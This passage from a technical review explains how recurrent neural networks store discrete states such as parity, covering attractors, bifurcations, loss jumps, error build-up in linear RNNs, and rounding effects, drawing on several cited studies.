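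They tested the simplest case, in which one neuron had to end near 0.8 or -0.8 depending on its first three inputs. Training could adjust those inputs and the weight w, and the remaining inputs were noise. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or w started small. In a second test they fixed w at 1.25 and lengthened the sequences, and success became very rare. This second test doesn't isolate the effect of the vanishing gradient, because the noise alone would probably have flipped the stored bit many times in a long sequence. The noise had a variance of 0.2, so a typical input was about 0.45, while this neuron can withstand a steady input of only 0.08.

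Parity is harder because the network must flip its bit as well as hold it. A single tanh neuron with an additive input can't do both. If its recurrent weight w is positive, the new state rises with the old one for any input, so no token can swap the high and low states. If w is negative, every weak input swaps them. The smallest parity network that Bengio and colleagues trained has two units and seven parameters. They note that their result also covers a network that jumps quickly between attractors, as a finite automaton does between its states, because the update still shrinks differences near each attractor.

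*Credit Assignment through Time*, by Bengio and Frasconi, reports results for this network with a label only at the end of each string. On longer strings, ordinary gradient descent had an error rate above 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result, did much better but needed far more training.

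These trials used strings of length T/2 to T, deliberately leaving out short ones. In the one-number linear network, leaving out short strings produces a long plateau. Bengio and colleagues also found that starting with short strings quickly brings the weights into the correct region. They believe that the nonlinear network also gets stuck in local minima on parity, which the one-number network doesn't have.

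### When attractors appear or vanish

The neuron has two attractors only if w is greater than 1. If w is between -1 and 1, the only attractor is 0, and the state decays to it from any starting value. The value w = 1 is a bifurcation, a parameter value at which attractors appear, vanish or change stability. Another bifurcation lies at w = -1, below which the state alternates between two values in a stable cycle. At w = -1.5 the values are 0.859 and -0.859, and every two steps shrink an error to about 16 per cent of its size. This neuron records whether the number of steps is odd or even, as a linear network with a fixed eigenvalue of -1 does.

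As w increases past 1, the two new attractors move apart gradually from 0, and at w = 1.01 they are only at ±0.17. With a bias, a small parameter change can make the final state jump. Suppose the neuron has w = 1.5 and a bias b, starts at 0.859 and should stay there. At b = -0.20 its state settles at 0.65. At b = -0.21 the positive attractor no longer exists and the state ends at -0.92, which raises the squared error from 0.04 to 3.2.

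This jump is visible only on long sequences. Just past the bifurcation, the state moves very slowly through the place where the attractor used to be. At b = -0.21 it takes about 80 steps to become negative, so a loss measured after 20 steps would hardly change.

According to *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023), Doya was the first to point out loss jumps, in 1992. Doya showed that a one-unit network can cross a bifurcation during training, and that the abrupt change in its behaviour can make the desired output unreachable. Doya also suggested that crossing a bifurcation might make gradients explode.

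Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, revisited Doya's one-unit example and argued that a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploding gradients. It isn't sufficient because the attractor that vanishes may be one the network wasn't using. It isn't necessary because the boundary between two basins can move past the network's starting state while both attractors survive. For example, with no bias, the neuron above goes from 0.01 to 0.86. A bias of -0.01 moves the boundary from 0 to 0.02, so the neuron goes from 0.01 to -0.86 instead, even though both attractors remain almost unchanged.

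Pascanu and colleagues describe the loss as a landscape with steep walls, where a gradient step taken at a wall can move the weights very far. They propose gradient clipping, which limits the length of a step when the gradient is too large.

Eisenmann and colleagues prove a firmer link for a class of networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The update of such a network is piecewise linear, so within each piece it has a matrix with eigenvalues. They show that different bifurcations affect the gradient in opposite ways:

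| What happens to a stable point or cycle | Gradient |
|---|---|
| It moves off to infinity as an eigenvalue reaches 1 | Explodes |
| It runs into the border between two linear pieces, and vanishes or changes its behaviour | Vanishes |
| An eigenvalue of a stable point reaches -1, with infinitely many two-state cycles around it | Vanishes |

They also wrote an algorithm, SCYFI, that searches for the fixed points and cycles of a ReLU network and computes them exactly. In a small example with two trainable parameters, the loss jumped as soon as the parameters crossed a bifurcation curve. They also trained a network with 272 parameters to reproduce the electrical activity of a rat or mouse neuron. Using SCYFI, they traced one of the steep jumps in its loss to a bifurcation in which a stable object moved off to infinity. The network had been reproducing the activity well, but after the bifurcation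 its state diverged.

That jump increased the loss, whereas for parity we need to explain a sudden drop. Eisenmann and colleagues recommend avoiding some bifurcations. They prove that generalised teacher forcing, which mixes the network's own state with one inferred from the data during training, prevents the exploding kind if enough of the inferred state is mixed in. In their example, it also gave a smooth loss curve and a much lower final loss.

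*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* suggested that bifurcations cause the walls in the loss, but *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) reports no connection between bifurcations and jumps in performance in its examples. Both can be right, since a bifurcation need not affect the states a network actually visits.

*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) addresses the apparent contradiction between theories in which bifurcations create useful attractors and training methods meant to suppress bifurcations. It studies abrupt changes in a network's dynamics, whether or not they are bifurcations. Gradients become unstable during these changes, but the changes eventually help, and encouraging them made networks learn the desired attractors faster.

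A network can also cross a bifurcation while its output improves steadily. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyses a large random network that starts with chaotic activity and learns to produce a constant output, which it also receives as input. As the output grows, this feedback weakens the chaotic activity until it stops at a critical output level. The learning rate affects when the network reaches this level but not the level itself. The network learns only one constant value, though, so it doesn't have to select between stored states.

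### A sudden improvement without a bifurcation

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) show in *Ghost mechanism* that a loss can drop abruptly even when no attractor appears or vanishes. They use the slow passage seen in the biased neuron at b = -0.21. The state still slows down for a while near the place where an attractor has just vanished, and they call this place a ghost.

Near a ghost, the state κ follows

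dκ/dt = r + κ².

If r is negative, there are two fixed points, one of them stable. If r is positive, there are none, and a state that starts at 0 escapes after a time π/(2√r). The task is to output 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T, so the state should escape at T, which requires r\* = π²/(4T²).

Training adjusts only r. If the output switches sharply at the moment of escape, the loss is simply the distance between the escape time and T:

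L(r) = |T - π/(2√r)| for r ≥ r\*/4, and L(r) = T below that.

The slope of the loss above r\* is π/(4r^(3/2)), which gets steeper as r falls. With small steps, r^(5/2) therefore decreases at a constant rate. The table shows a run that starts at ten times the target.

| r divided by r\* | Share of training time used | Loss relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 43% |
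| 1.1 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

For T = 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, this calculation predicts that the descent ends at about step 1,500, which is when Dinc and colleagues saw the loss drop in their simulation. The parameter r stays positive throughout the run, so the system never crosses the bifurcation at r = 0. As in linear networks that learn to integrate, the loss drops sharply because a small change in a slow system has a large effect on its timing.

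The same steepness makes training fragile. If a step takes r below r\*/4, the state doesn't escape before 2T, the output is always 0, and the loss is flat. Dinc and colleagues call this the no-learning zone. Gradient descent overshoots into it if the learning rate exceeds 3π⁴/(32T⁵), about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100. Doubling the delay makes this limit 32 times smaller. Momentum and adaptive step sizes can make overshooting more likely, because both may lengthen the steps just before the steep part.

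Dinc and colleagues then trained a network of 100 tanh neurons whose recurrent matrix has rank one, so a single number describes its state. With a low learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly and the network stopped just short of a bifurcation. With a higher rate, the network crossed the bifurcation, the gradient fell almost to zero, and learning stopped permanently. The researchers report that their account also applies to networks without the rank restriction. Training in those networks was more stable when more of the recurrent matrix could change and when the outputs were less confident.

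A delayed switch needs only a slow passage, whereas tracking parity at unlimited length needs a state that lasts. In a short test, a ghost can look like an attractor. For example, the biased neuron at b = -0.21 would hold a positive value through 40 steps but lose it before step 100. A nonlinear network could therefore also fit its training lengths and fail on longer ones, and its training loss would not show the problem.

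### From a tree of states to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe studied parity itself, training a ReLU network on all 2,046 strings of up to ten bits. They used plain gradient descent on the squared error, in batches of 128, for 1,000 passes through the data. They used no momentum and no penalty on large weights, so neither can explain why the network worked on longer strings.

At each stage of training, they extracted an automaton from the network. They recorded the network's state after every training string and treated two states as the same if the distance between them was less than 0.01 times the states' standard deviation. They then recorded which state follows each state when the network reads a 0 or a 1.

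The starting weights were small, so many of the network's states nearly coincided at first, and the automaton had few states and random outputs. The automaton then grew into a full tree with one state per string. At this stage the network had memorised its training set and had no rule for longer strings. States began to merge when the training loss reached zero, and once the mergers had made the automaton finite, the error fell at every tested length, up to 10,000 bits.

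Merging states can make the network correct on strings of every length. Suppose the network is correct on all training strings, and every ten-bit string leads to the same state as some shorter string. The two strings must then have the same parity. Adding the same bit to both leads to the same state again. The extended shorter string is still a training string, so the network is correct on both. Repeating the argument covers strings of any length. The argument assumes that the states coincide exactly.

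### Which states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe explain merging with a model of two strings whose states lie close together. It lets training move both states freely, and also lets it adjust the output after each of the N continuations that the training set contains for both strings. For small distances the outputs depend almost linearly on the states, and the model has an exact solution. The squared distance between the two states ends at

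D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B), with A = d² - K·s² and B = K·g².

Here d is the starting distance between the states, and s measures how strongly the outputs initially respond to a difference between the states (s² is an average over the continuations). g² is the average squared difference between the correct answers for the two strings. K is N times the ratio of the states' learning rate to the outputs' learning rate.

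The states merge (D = 0) if B = 0 and A is negative. B is zero only if the two strings require the same output after every continuation, which for parity means that both contain an odd number of ones or both an even number. A is negative if the outputs respond strongly enough to the initial difference between the states. Moving the states together is then an efficient way to remove the error this difference causes. Otherwise, training mostly makes the outputs less sensitive to the difference, and the states stay apart.

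For example, if two strings of equal parity have d² = 0.01 and K·s² is 0.05, then A = -0.04 and the states merge. If K·s² is 0.004 instead, then A = 0.006, and the distance only shrinks from 0.1 to 0.077.

The condition also depends on the size of the starting weights. Let G be the factor by which the untrained update shrinks distances, with G < 1. Van Rossem and Saxe estimate that two strings with equal answers merge if

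C < N · G^(n-m),

where m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Small starting weights make G small. When m is greater than n, this makes the right-hand side large, and so does a large training set, through N. Both did help in the experiments.

The formula also predicts that long strings merge more readily than short ones, but only if G is below about ½, because each extra bit in a string halves the number of continuations that fit within ten bits, which works against merging. G was probably below ½ here, since the starting weights were a tenth of their usual size. In the trained network, mergers did begin only once the shorter string of a pair had reached a certain length.

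All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future answer, as the condition requires. If that count comes from a single network, it is only about a tenth of all pairs with equal parity. The final automaton therefore had many more states than the two parity needs. A standard procedure for removing duplicates reduced it to two, so the extra states were redundant. Some pairs may have stayed separate because they never came close enough for the model to apply.

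The model with two equally fast states doesn't explain why the tree grows first, which Van Rossem and Saxe attribute to unequal speeds. A string of n bits uses the recurrent weights n times, so as those weights change, its state should move at a speed roughly proportional to n. If one state of a pair moves faster, the two can drift apart before they come together. As this predicts, states were more likely to separate at first when their strings differed more in length.

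The average distance between states grew throughout training, so many states did not fall below the fixed threshold simply because all states moved closer together. The same pattern appeared with tanh in place of ReLU and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. These random tasks generally aren't group-word problems, so they don't show whether a network learns S3 or S5 in the same way.

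### Is a merged state an attractor?

The experiments show that many strings lead to nearly the same state. An attractor must also pull the network's state back after a disturbance, but van Rossem and Saxe report no test of this. They also didn't measure slopes or eigenvalues of the update, so it's unknown whether the network crossed a bifurcation when its states merged.

Accuracy on the long strings is indirect evidence that the update doesn't steadily enlarge the differences between merged states. Merged states can differ by up to 0.01 standard deviations. If the update enlarged a difference of that size by just 0.1 per cent per bit, it would grow about 22,000-fold over 10,000 bits, to more than 200 standard deviations, and the answers would probably be wrong. Accuracy doesn't show whether the update reduces the differences or only preserves them.

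The automaton more strongly suggests that the update reduces at least some differences. The shortest strings never merge with others, so the network never returns to their states after leaving them. On a long run of zeros, the network must eventually repeat a state, because the automaton is finite. The state where this repetition begins then has two predecessors, one that the network passed through only once and one that recurs. Reading a 0 takes both to the same state, to within the merging threshold. An update that preserved all distances couldn't do this. But the argument covers only differences between states that the training strings produce, and noise could push the state in other directions.

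To settle whether a nonlinear recurrent network holds a discrete state, one could add a little noise to its state after 100 bits, feed the same further bits to the disturbed and undisturbed copies, and measure whether their states converge.

SCYFI could also help, because a constant input only changes a ReLU network's bias. On a run of zeros, a parity network that latches should have at least two separate attractors, one for each answer. On a run of ones, it should have a stable cycle of even length. Running SCYFI at successive checkpoints would show whether these attractors form before, while, or after the states merge.

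## Is the state held by a trained linear network an attractor?

The state held by a trained linear RNN is not an attractor. If the network's updates keep the group elements exactly separated, they also preserve any error in the directions that distinguish those elements. Small errors therefore build up until the decoder mistakes one element for another. Some linear networks still stay accurate for a thousand tokens because their errors grow slowly relative to the distance between states.

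### Why an affine update cannot correct these errors

The argument comes from Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. They consider strings that leave every group element unchanged, such as "11" in parity or the same swap twice in S3. The updates for such a string combine into one affine update, F(h) = A h + b. Suppose the network represents each group element g by a state c_g, and F returns each of these states to itself. Then for any two elements g and g',

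A(c_g - c_g') = F(c_g) - F(c_g') = c_g - c_g'.

The additive term b cancels in the subtraction, so A leaves every difference between two representations unchanged, along with every combination of such differences. These combinations form what Chung and colleagues call the symbolic subspace. If an error e lies in this subspace, then F(c_g + e) = c_g + e, so the string leaves the error unchanged.

In the one-number parity network, reading a 1 multiplies the state by a. Suppose a = -1 and the state is 1.1 when it should be 1. Two ones take the state to -1.1 and back to 1.1, so the error of 0.1 remains. With a = -0.99, two ones shrink the error to 0.098, but they also shrink the correct state from 1 to 0.980, so the error is still 10 per cent of the correct state. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the states don't return to where they started, but the same subtraction still applies.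 If F multiplies every difference between representations by some number r, it also multiplies errors in the symbolic subspace by r.

A nonlinear update can avoid this because its slope, unlike that of an affine update, can vary from point to point. The tanh neuron from the previous section has two attractors. Both are fixed points, so the average slope between them must also be 1, but the slope is below 1 near each attractor and above 1 in the middle. The neuron therefore shrinks small errors near each attractor while keeping the two attractors apart.

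A network may also use several hidden states for one group element. Chung and colleagues show that the theorem then holds for the average state of each element, as long as the averages differ. If the network keeps returning to a finite set of hidden states, the theorem extends to the differences between any of them. Errors along those differences persist because repeating the string enough times returns each state to itself.

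### How long tracking can last

A trained network only approximates the exact updates, so it adds a little error as it reads. To measure the effect, Chung and colleagues look at the state through the network's linear readout W. The spread R(t) is the average distance at step t between a readout and the mean readout for the correct group element. The separation M(t) is the smallest distance between the means of two different elements. Their ratio is

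q(t) = R(t)/M(t).

If q is below ½, a readout at the average distance from its own mean is still closer to that mean than to any other. They therefore use ½ as the threshold for telling the elements apart.

Suppose each pass through a string that changes nothing adds the same error η, and the separation stays at M. The spread then grows in proportion to the number of passes, and q reaches ½ after about

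T_cross ≈ M / (2‖Wη‖)

passes. For parity with readouts near 1 and -1, M is 2, so a drift of 0.001 per step leads to a crossing after 1,000 steps. If the errors had random signs, they would partly cancel and grow only with the square root of time, and the crossing would take about a million steps. A network's horizon therefore depends as much on whether its errors point the same way as on their size. The drift η can't be recovered from a trained network, so experiments can test the formula only through its consequences.

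### Accuracy up to 1,000 tokens

Chung and colleagues trained networks on parity, Z6 and S3 with a curriculum that lengthened sequences from 2 to 60 tokens, then tested them on lengths from 100 to 1,000. The table gives the longest length at which the best of 81 runs was at least 90 per cent accurate. An entry of 60 means the network learned the training lengths but failed at 100, and a dash means it didn't complete the curriculum.

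| Network | Parity, 1 / 2 layers | Z6, 1 / 2 layers | S3, 1 / 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, range [0,1] | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba, range [-1,1] | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Simplified AUSSM | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Gated DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet-2, Kimi Delta Attention (same scores) | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
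| Gated DeltaProduct, two factors | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Linear RNN, fixed transition | – / 100 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Token-gated RNN | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh RNN (nonlinear) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN (nonlinear) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The token-gated RNN multiplies the state by a dense matrix and then scales each entry by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the token, so its update is affine. In the state-gated RNN, the gate also depends on the old state, which makes the update nonlinear.

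Both nonlinear networks reached 1,000 tokens in every setting, with all three seeds at the chosen hyperparameters. Seven of the affine architectures also reached 1,000 tokens on parity, which leaves more room for error because it has only two states. If k states sit evenly around a circle, a decoder that picks the nearest one tolerates an angular error of up to 180°/k, which is 90° for parity but only 30° for Z6.

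On S3, the only affine network to reach 1,000 was the two-layer token-gated RNN. Its three seeds had a mean of 467 and a standard deviation of 462, which corresponds to one run reaching 1,000 and two reaching 200. So an affine network can track S3 far beyond its training length, but even the best settings didn't produce such a network reliably.

Error build-up doesn't explain every failure in the table. Mamba in the extended range can't represent Z6 or S3 at unlimited length, whatever its depth, so it must have lasted 100 to 200 tokens by using a solution that works only on short sequences. Gated DeltaProduct is a fairer test because it can represent S3 in one layer, apart from the effect of a gate that slowly shrinks the state. It failed after 400 tokens. The horizons also differ between studies. Shakerinava and colleagues' best one-layer AUSSM lasted 940 tokens on Z6, compared with 200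 here, although both results came from searches of 81 runs.

### An error injected at step 20

To test error correction directly, Chung and colleagues ran one-layer networks twice on each of 200 S3 sequences. In one run, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the state at step 20. The table shows the median difference between the two runs, relative to the injected noise, at the longest length the network could handle, or at step 60 if it never learned the task.

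| Network | Later step | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, range [0,1] | 60 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Mamba, range [-1,1] | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated RNN | 500 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the nonlinear networks, the error fell by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. This result is useful evidence that nonlinear networks can learn a state that recovers from disturbances, because Van Rossem and Saxe did not run this test on their parity networks.

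The tanh network still has a cloud of states for each group element, not a single point. At step 1,000, the typical distance from a state to its element's mean was 0.65 times the smallest distance between two elements' means, even counting only deviations within the symbolic subspace. A disturbed copy returns to the path of the undisturbed copy, but that path also depends on recent tokens, so states for the same element differ.

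In the three versions of Mamba, the error shrinks because the whole state decays, including the stored answer. Gated DeltaProduct reduces the error only to 0.44. These figures cover the whole state, so some of the reduction may have happened outside the symbolic subspace. Dividing the error within that subspace by the separation at the same step would test the theorem more directly.

The token-gated network multiplied the error by 400 billion, or about 5.7 per cent per step, and was still at least 90 per cent accurate at step 500. It could remain accurate because the states for different elements also moved apart. Growth offers some protection against new noise of a fixed size, which matters less as the signal gets larger, but not against errors from slightly wrong weights, which grow with the state. At 5.7 per cent per step, a state that starts at size 1 would also exceed the range of 32-bit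 numbers after about 1,600 steps. Mamba and DeltaNet in the extended range can't grow like this, because their transitions never lengthen a vector.

### Does the crossing predict failure?

On S3, q was above ½ from the start in the two networks that never learned the task (Mamba in the original range and Mamba-3). In Mamba in the extended range, Gated DeltaProduct and the token-gated RNN, q started below ½ and rose above it before accuracy fell below 90 per cent. In the nonlinear networks, q stayed below ½.

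Chung and colleagues compared the step at which the crossing occurred with the longest length a network could handle, using the 107 S3 runs that learned the training lengths and later crossed. On logarithmic scales the correlation was 0.87, so the crossing accounts for about three quarters of the variation. Any threshold from ½ to 4 gives a correlation between 0.87 and 0.90. At the longest length a network could handle, the median q was 0.97. The trained readouts therefore typically failed when the spread was about equal to the separation, rather than half of it.

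The correlation between spread and failure doesn't show what causes the spread. Any decoder fails when the clouds for different elements overlap, even if they overlap because the network never represented the group. The location of the spread is better evidence of the mechanism. In extended Mamba and the token-gated RNN, most of the spread was outside the symbolic subspace at first, and the part inside became larger near the point of failure. In Gated DeltaProduct, the larger part was inside from the start. This fits the theorem that errors inside the subspace can't be corrected.

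### Comparison with latching

Unlike a latch, which stores one of a few separate values, an exact linear tracker can store any value in a continuous range. An affine update that leaves two states unchanged also leaves every state on the line through them unchanged. With a = -1, the parity network preserves 0.7 or 1.3 as accurately as 1, and only the decoder turns the number into a bit.

The closest established concept is the continuous attractor, which neuroscientists use to model memory for quantities such as the direction an animal is facing. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a continuous set of fixed points. The state returns to the set if pushed off it, but stays where it was pushed if moved along it. A linear tracker matches this definition, over input strings that leave the tracked value unchanged, if its updates shrink every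 direction outside the symbolic subspace. Howe's networks of full reflections shrink no direction, so their states aren't attractors even in this weaker sense.

The difference matters most when noise is added repeatedly. The next table is for a long run of ones, with a starting state of 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 added after every step. The last row is for a tanh neuron with weight -1.5, which flips between two values on such a run, as parity does.

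| Update | Size of signal after 1,000 steps | Typical noise in the state | Noise relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| h → -0.99h | 0.00004 | 0.07 | 1,600 |
| h → -h | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| h → -1.01h | 21,000 | 1,500 | 0.07 |
| h → tanh(-1.5h) | 0.86 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

With a = -1, the noise grows as the square root of time and becomes as large as the signal after about 10,000 steps. In the tanh neuron, the noise stays near 0.011 however long the run is.

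In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casey (1996) studies the attractor structure of recurrent networks that carry out finite-state computation. According to the summary in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* ("DTRNN" means discrete-time recurrent neural network), a network that carries out such computation robustly must divide its state space into separate closed regions with nonempty interiors, one for each state of the automaton. The linear parity network can meet this condition with, for example, the intervals from 0.5 to 1.5 and from -1.5 to -0.5. But an input of 1 maps each interval exactly onto the other, so noise can push a state near the edge out of its interval. For the same input, the tanh neuron maps the first interval to values between -0.98 and -0.64, well inside the second.

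Latching and linear tracking also occur at different points relative to a bifurcation. The linear parity solution is exactly at the critical value, a = -1, between decay to 0 and unlimited growth. The tanh neuron also has a critical weight of -1, but it latches at weights below -1, where the nonlinearity stops the growth.

For this reason a latch tolerates inaccurate weights much better than a linear network does. Changing the tanh neuron's weight from -1.5 to -1.485 moves its two values only from ±0.859 to ±0.853. With the same 1 per cent change in a, from -1 to -0.99, the linear network loses most of its signal within 100 ones. Ságodi and colleagues find that almost any small change destroys a continuous attractor but leaves a surface along which the state drifts slowly, so the memory still works for a limited time. Their theorem assumes that this surface is bounded, and a linear tracker's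 is not, but the conclusion is easy to check for the parity network. An eigenvalue of -(1 - ε) preserves most of the signal for fewer than 1/ε ones.

The linear tracker has an advantage in training because the same product of matrices carries errors forward and gradients backward, so a network that doesn't shrink errors doesn't shrink gradients either. With a = -1, the gradient keeps its full size however many steps it passes back through, while in the latching neuron it soon vanishes. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) makes the same connection for continuous attractors. In its analysis, differences along the stored quantity neither grow nor shrink, which supports both lasting memory and sensitivity to early inputs. Bengio and colleagues described a conflict between resisting noise and keeping a usable gradient, and the linear tracker keeps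 the gradient but gives up resistance to noise.

The two kinds of memory also arise differently. In the one-number calculation, *a* moves towards -1 ever more slowly during training, and no new attractor forms. A tanh neuron has to cross its critical value before it can latch, and noise during training can push it farther past that value. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added noise to tanh networks of 20 units while training them on parity and other simple languages. The active neurons moved to the flat ends of the tanh function, where noise hardly changes the output. After a disturbance, the states returned to tight clusters within a few steps. Networks trained on strings of at most 100 symbols remained perfectly accurate on strings of a million. A linear update has no flat region, so training with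 noise couldn't produce this kind of correction.

### Do readouts and normalisation correct errors?

Linear RNNs contain nonlinear parts, and a decoder can turn a state of 1.1 into the right answer, but the state remains 1.1 and the next update starts from there. In a stack of layers, the next layer may receive a corrected signal, but the correction doesn't return to the layer that holds the running product, so an error there persists. If the network receives its own answers as later inputs, as a language model does when it generates text, the corrected answer can reach the state.

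Putting normalisation inside the recurrence makes the update nonlinear, but this may not be enough to make the state an attractor. Chung and colleagues tested several operations inside a one-layer network on S3. Versions with tanh, ReLU, maximum, minimum or sorting of pairs all reached 1,000 tokens. Versions that rescaled the whole state to length 1 or used layer normalisation (a standard way of rescaling a vector) did not complete the curriculum. Rescaling corrects the length of a state but not its direction, so it can't fix an angular error on a circle of states. In one dimension, however, it leaves only 1 or -1, which would be a perfect latch for parity. The two failures are weak evidence about drift, because these versions had only three runs each and never learned the training lengths.

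### Can rounding hold a state?

Computers round every number they store, so no real network is exactly linear. Rounding also affects recursive digital filters, which, like recurrent networks, feed their output back into the next step. *Maximum amplitude zero-input limit cycles in digital filters* describes how rounding can keep such a filter cycling through nonzero values after its input has stopped.

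Rounding can also stop a slow decay. In *Lost in Rounding*, Weng, Chen and Liu (2026) studied bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. If a step changes a stored value by less than about 0.2 per cent, rounding to the nearest available number cancels the change. A parity network with a = -0.999 could therefore hold its signal indefinitely in bf16, whereas in exact arithmetic it would lose 63 per cent of the signal after 1,000 ones.

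Rounding corrects only errors smaller than the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. With a = -1, a state of 0.999 rounds to 1, which removes the error, but a state of 0.9 rounds to about 0.898 and then keeps that magnitude. Each representable number becomes its own tiny attractor, so the network preserves a state with a large error as reliably as the correct one.

Rounding errors can also push repeatedly in the same direction. When Weng and colleagues stored the recurrent state of six deployed language models in bf16 instead of 32 bits, five of them produced longer reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 85.6 to 70.8 per cent. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average to zero, restored the accuracy. But it also lets slow decay continue, which removes the freezing that would help the parity network. *ReplaySSM* (2026)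 adds that stochastic rounding leaves random errors, which accumulate most in heads with slow decay. A head that tracks a group should barely decay, so it is especially exposed to these errors.

### Gates, overwriting and resets

The theorem does not limit what gates can do outside the symbolic subspace, so they can shrink errors there. According to *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026), a 1 per cent disturbance at token 1,024 in a large language model built on Gated DeltaNet fell to about a third of its original size within 80 to 1,382 tokens and to a tenth within about 2,900. Decay alone would have taken tens of thousands of tokens. The errors faded sooner because each new write overwrites what the state held along its key.

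Overwriting removes the old information along with the error, because the same decay and erasure act on both, as the equations in *LeapQuant* (2026) show. A language model can often tolerate this loss because later text supplies new content to store, but a permutation tracker has to keep the running product. A Householder factor erases an error along its key when it overwrites, but only flips the error's sign when it reflects. *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) also points out that repeated erasure along one key never removes errors perpendicular to it.

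Resets are an exception. If a token sets the state to a fixed value whatever came before, its transition can be the zero matrix, which removes every earlier error. Grazzi and colleagues use such transitions in their proof that stacked linear layers can recognise any regular language. The theorem on affine errors doesn't apply to strings with a reset, because a reset sends every state to the same value, so the string can't return two different states to themselves. Group-word problems contain no resets, since every operation can be undone. In the Python traces, print statements could act similarly to resets.

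### Which parts of the bifurcation account carry over

Linear networks are also sensitive near a critical value, as their loss becomes sharply curved when an eigenvalue approaches 1 or -1. They also have a direct counterpart to one of the bifurcations that Eisenmann and colleagues linked to exploding gradients. In the update h → λh + b with nonzero b, the fixed point b/(1 - λ) goes to infinity as λ approaches 1.

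ReLU networks have a bifurcation at an eigenvalue of -1, where infinitely many two-state cycles surround a fixed point, much as in the exact linear parity solution. If the eigenvalue falls below -1, the state grows. In a ReLU network, the growing state can enter a region with a different matrix, which may bring it back and create a lasting cycle. A linear RNN uses the same matrix for a given token wherever the state is, so the state keeps growing.

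A linear network can't develop separate attractors for different answers during training. An affine update with two fixed points also fixes every point on the line between them, so it has no basins with a boundary that training could move. A sudden rise in a linear network's accuracy therefore can't come from new attractors forming. In Mamba and DeltaNet with the extended range, training also can't push a multiplier past the critical value of -1, because the allowed range ends there.
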